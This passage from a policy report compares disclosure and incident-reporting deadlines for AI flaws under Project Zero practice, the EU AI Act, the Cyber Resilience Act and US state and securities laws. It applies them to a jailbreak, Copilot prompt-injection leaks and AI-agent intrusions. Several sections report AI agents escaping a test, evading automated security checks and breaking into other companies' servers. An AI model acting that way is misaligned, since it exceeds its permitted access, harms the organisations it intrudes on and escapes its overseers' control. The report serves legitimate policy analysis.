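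Google Project Zero's own records are more recent but weaker evidence. In 2020 Google said that vendors fixed 97.7% of its reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the team's running list of reports, allows a similar calculation for 2026. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) in time and three more within 101 days. The other six were still open.

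The two percentages may be based on different ways of counting reports, and 46 is a small number. But five of the six overdue flaws are in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and three of those date from March. A published deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the finder and the vendor belong to the same company. The list has no comparison group, so it can't show how long vendors would have taken without a deadline.

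Two of the fixed flaws were Microsoft's, both in Windows, and the company repaired them in 8 and 19 days. Each of the five Copilot fixes described earlier took at least 28 days. Two Windows flaws are too few to show that Google's deadline caused the faster repairs, and a flaw in Windows may be easier to fix than an assistant's tendency to follow planted instructions.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to jailbreaks. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the finder will publish the details when it expires. If a jailbreak unlocks instructions for a weapon, a responsible finder will not publish it, and the company knows that. Publicity also doesn't always force repairs. The Reddit method behind the Ben-Gurion study still worked on many models after more than seven months in public, although a Reddit post puts less pressure on a company than a formal notice. OpenAI mitigated Time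 Bandit within CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without the deadline.

Google Project Zero has another practice that seems better suited to jailbreaks. Willis (2025), a member of Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team discloses within about a week that it has reported a flaw. It names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The same four facts about a jailbreak would give an attacker almost no information, and they would embarrass a company that had done nothing after three months. For the Ben-Gurion study, they would also have shown who received the report and when, which is one of the main questions about it.

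### Answering a journalist

There is no agreed deadline for a company to answer a reporter's request for comment. A reporter may allow a few hours for a breaking story and several weeks for an investigation, and a company that misses the deadline does not break any disclosure rule.

A company can rarely reproduce a jailbreak within a few hours, but by then it can say whether it has received the report and when it expects to know more.

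Researchers can make it easier for a company to respond by telling it when they plan to publish. CERT/CC promises not to surprise vendors and normally shows them a draft a week or two before publication, which gives a press office time to find the engineer who knows the answer. A company with that warning has much less excuse for replying with a link to an old blog post.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European law that comes closest to requiring reports of incidents like those of summer 2026. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to their supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate.

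Nolan gives the deadlines under Article 55 as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Those figures actually come from a voluntary code of practice. The law itself requires reports "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The day counts are in European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with severe risks:

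- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A company that has not signed the code still has to report, but nobody has told it how many days it has.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or in some cases from when it has good reason to suspect it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and those days would not have counted toward the deadline. The code partly addresses this delay by requiring signatories to monitor news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident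 Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes.

The first report must cover the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must also record what it does not yet know. The root cause analysis can come later, but the company must provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report requires more than OpenAI told the public on 21 July, when its first post left out the dates of the escape and the intrusion. But EU confidentiality rules cover these reports, so the public would not have learned more from them.

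According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives them 24 hours after learning of the event to warn the authorities, and 72 hours to send more detail. They must complete their report on a vulnerability within 14 days of having a fix, or on a severe incident within a month.

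The reports go to the national cyber incident team in the country where the company has its main European base and, except in unusual circumstances, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) says the reports usually stay out of public view. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain what they can do, but has no fixed deadline for this. If it takes too long, the national team can tell users itself.

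The law covers some cloud services. Werry and colleagues say it applies to connected software, such as mobile apps, and to the back-end services those products need to work. A chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it could therefore count. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot available only through a website, and the lawyers warn that companies often find these boundaries hard to draw.

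The larger limit is that the duty to report covers only flaws that attackers have exploited. Two of the ReLeak flaws in Copilot let an attacker steal data without a click, and Microsoft fixed them in November, two months after the duty began. Cato knew of no customers affected by attacks. If Microsoft knew of none either, it did not have to report the flaws, however long they had existed. The requirement to fix known weaknesses through security updates does not start until December 2027.

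The 24-hour deadline may also be difficult to enforce. The 24 hours start when a manufacturer becomes aware of a vulnerability. ENISA's reporting website opened on the day the duty began, but it had no field for recording that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

### American laws

Two American states have passed laws on incidents involving the most advanced models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. OpenAI (2026) published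 a framework in May explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU code.

California sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. A model escaping its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company's servers would not normally qualify. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had evaded automated security checks. Someone could argue that this was deception, but they would also have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

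New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state. Under the terms agreed with legislators, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", meaning the German wiki and Hugging Face incidents. California's definitions support his claim about both.

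The federal government could still weaken or override the California and New York laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so overriding either one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

US securities rules work differently because they protect investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a publicly traded company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The filing is public, but the Attorney General can delay it for national security or public safety reasons. The rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. If one listed company's AI agent broke into another's servers, the victim might have to file even though the company running the agent did not.

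| Law | What triggers it | First deadline | Who receives the report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability under attack, or a severe incident affecting a product | 24 hours | A national cyber incident team and ENISA; affected users get a separate notice | Usually not |
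| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in urgent cases | Only in anonymised summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | The state | Not directly |
| US securities rule | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a filing | Yes |

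### Does Article 55 cover a model that nobody can buy?

The Next Web argues that the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says an unreleased research model drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI may have had no duty under Article 55 to report the intrusion, the most serious known break-in by AI agents.

One answer is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release that month, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, but the code of practice counts a version with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The argument is weaker if the release came after the intrusion, because the model would not yet have been on the market.

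Companies that sign the code also agree to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". That could cover a model still being tested. But the wording implies that the model will reach the market, which a research prototype may never do. The code is also voluntary, so it would be odd if signing it gave a company legal duties that are not in the Act.

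Specialists disagree about which incidents the law requires companies to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The obvious test would be an intrusion by unreleased models alone. Anthropic has already disclosed a similar case, in which an unreleased research model was responsible for one of its three incidents with Irregular. The other two involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, so a strict reading of the law could require reports on those two but not the third, even though all three came from the same investigation.

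This gap matters because companies often test their most capable models before anyone outside can use them, and may switch off the safeguards to do it. California's SB 53 avoids the problem because it applies to developers that train the largest models, whether or not they release them. But its threshold of injury or catastrophe excludes most break-ins, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside both laws for different reasons.

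### The clocks applied to three cases

The table applies these rules to a jailbreak like the Ben-Gurion team's, a Copilot leak like ReLeak, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, assuming only an unreleased model was involved.

| Clock | Universal jailbreak reported by researchers | Copilot data leak found by researchers | Intrusion by an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the reporter | Two or three business days, by custom | The same | The same, if the victim or an outsider reports it |
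| Fix and publish | 45 days if CERT/CC takes the case | 45 to 120 days, depending on the finder | Only for software flaws that the model exploited |
| Notify an authority | No duty unless serious harm follows | No Cyber Resilience Act duty unless someone exploits it; then 24 hours | EU: disputed, and five days under the code if it applies. California: only above the threshold |
| Notify victims | No victims yet | Affected users, if someone exploits it; no fixed deadline | No duty under these laws to tell the organisation that the model broke into |
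| Answer a journalist | No agreed period | No agreed period | No agreed period |

None of these laws required the companies to answer the Ben-Gurion team or the Guardian, so replying was a matter of good practice. If someone had used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the EU code's reporting period could have started, but only once the company knew its model was involved.

People who find a Copilot leak have more influence over it, because they can publish what they found. Of the five Copilot fixes described earlier, only the one for CVE-2026-78501 certainly took less than 90 days. If attackers had stolen personal data through any of these flaws, EU data protection law could also have required notice to a regulator within 72 hours.

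When a developer's model breaks into someone else's systems, the AI Act and the code require the developer to inform the AI Office and identify the victim in its report, but neither requires it to contact the victim. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed its models' break-ins, and a report to the AI Office would not have prompted them to change their passwords.

Another company, JFrog, might have had a duty to report if the intrusion had come two months later. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's product Artifactory, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their own products. JFrog might have had 24 hours to report the flaws after learning what the agents had done. The duty would depend on whether regulators treat an AI agent's escape from a test as an attack.

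### Reports and enforcement so far

OpenAI has sent the Commission at least one incident report, about the German wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The agents used the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks before researchers made it public. Without the report's date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the story broke.

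The legal basis for the report is also unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applied. OpenAI may have filed as a precaution. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to encourage such filings.

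OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this as a breach of the EU's rules, but also says the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. A company could reasonably be unsure about the threshold, though a short report would have taken OpenAI little effort.

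The Commission may also have heard about the summer's largest incidents informally. An unconfirmed account, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes an official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. That would be quick, but a private conversation may not have included all the details the code requires in a report.

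The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the summer's incidents as the first test of those powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

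American officials have had to rely on requests and subpoenas. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena. Officials can learn a great deal this way, but only after they know there is something to ask about.

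OpenAI has also set its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing an internal process for staff to report safety issues. Unlike a report to the AI Office, the six reports are public, so outsiders can compare them with their own findings. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it at any time.
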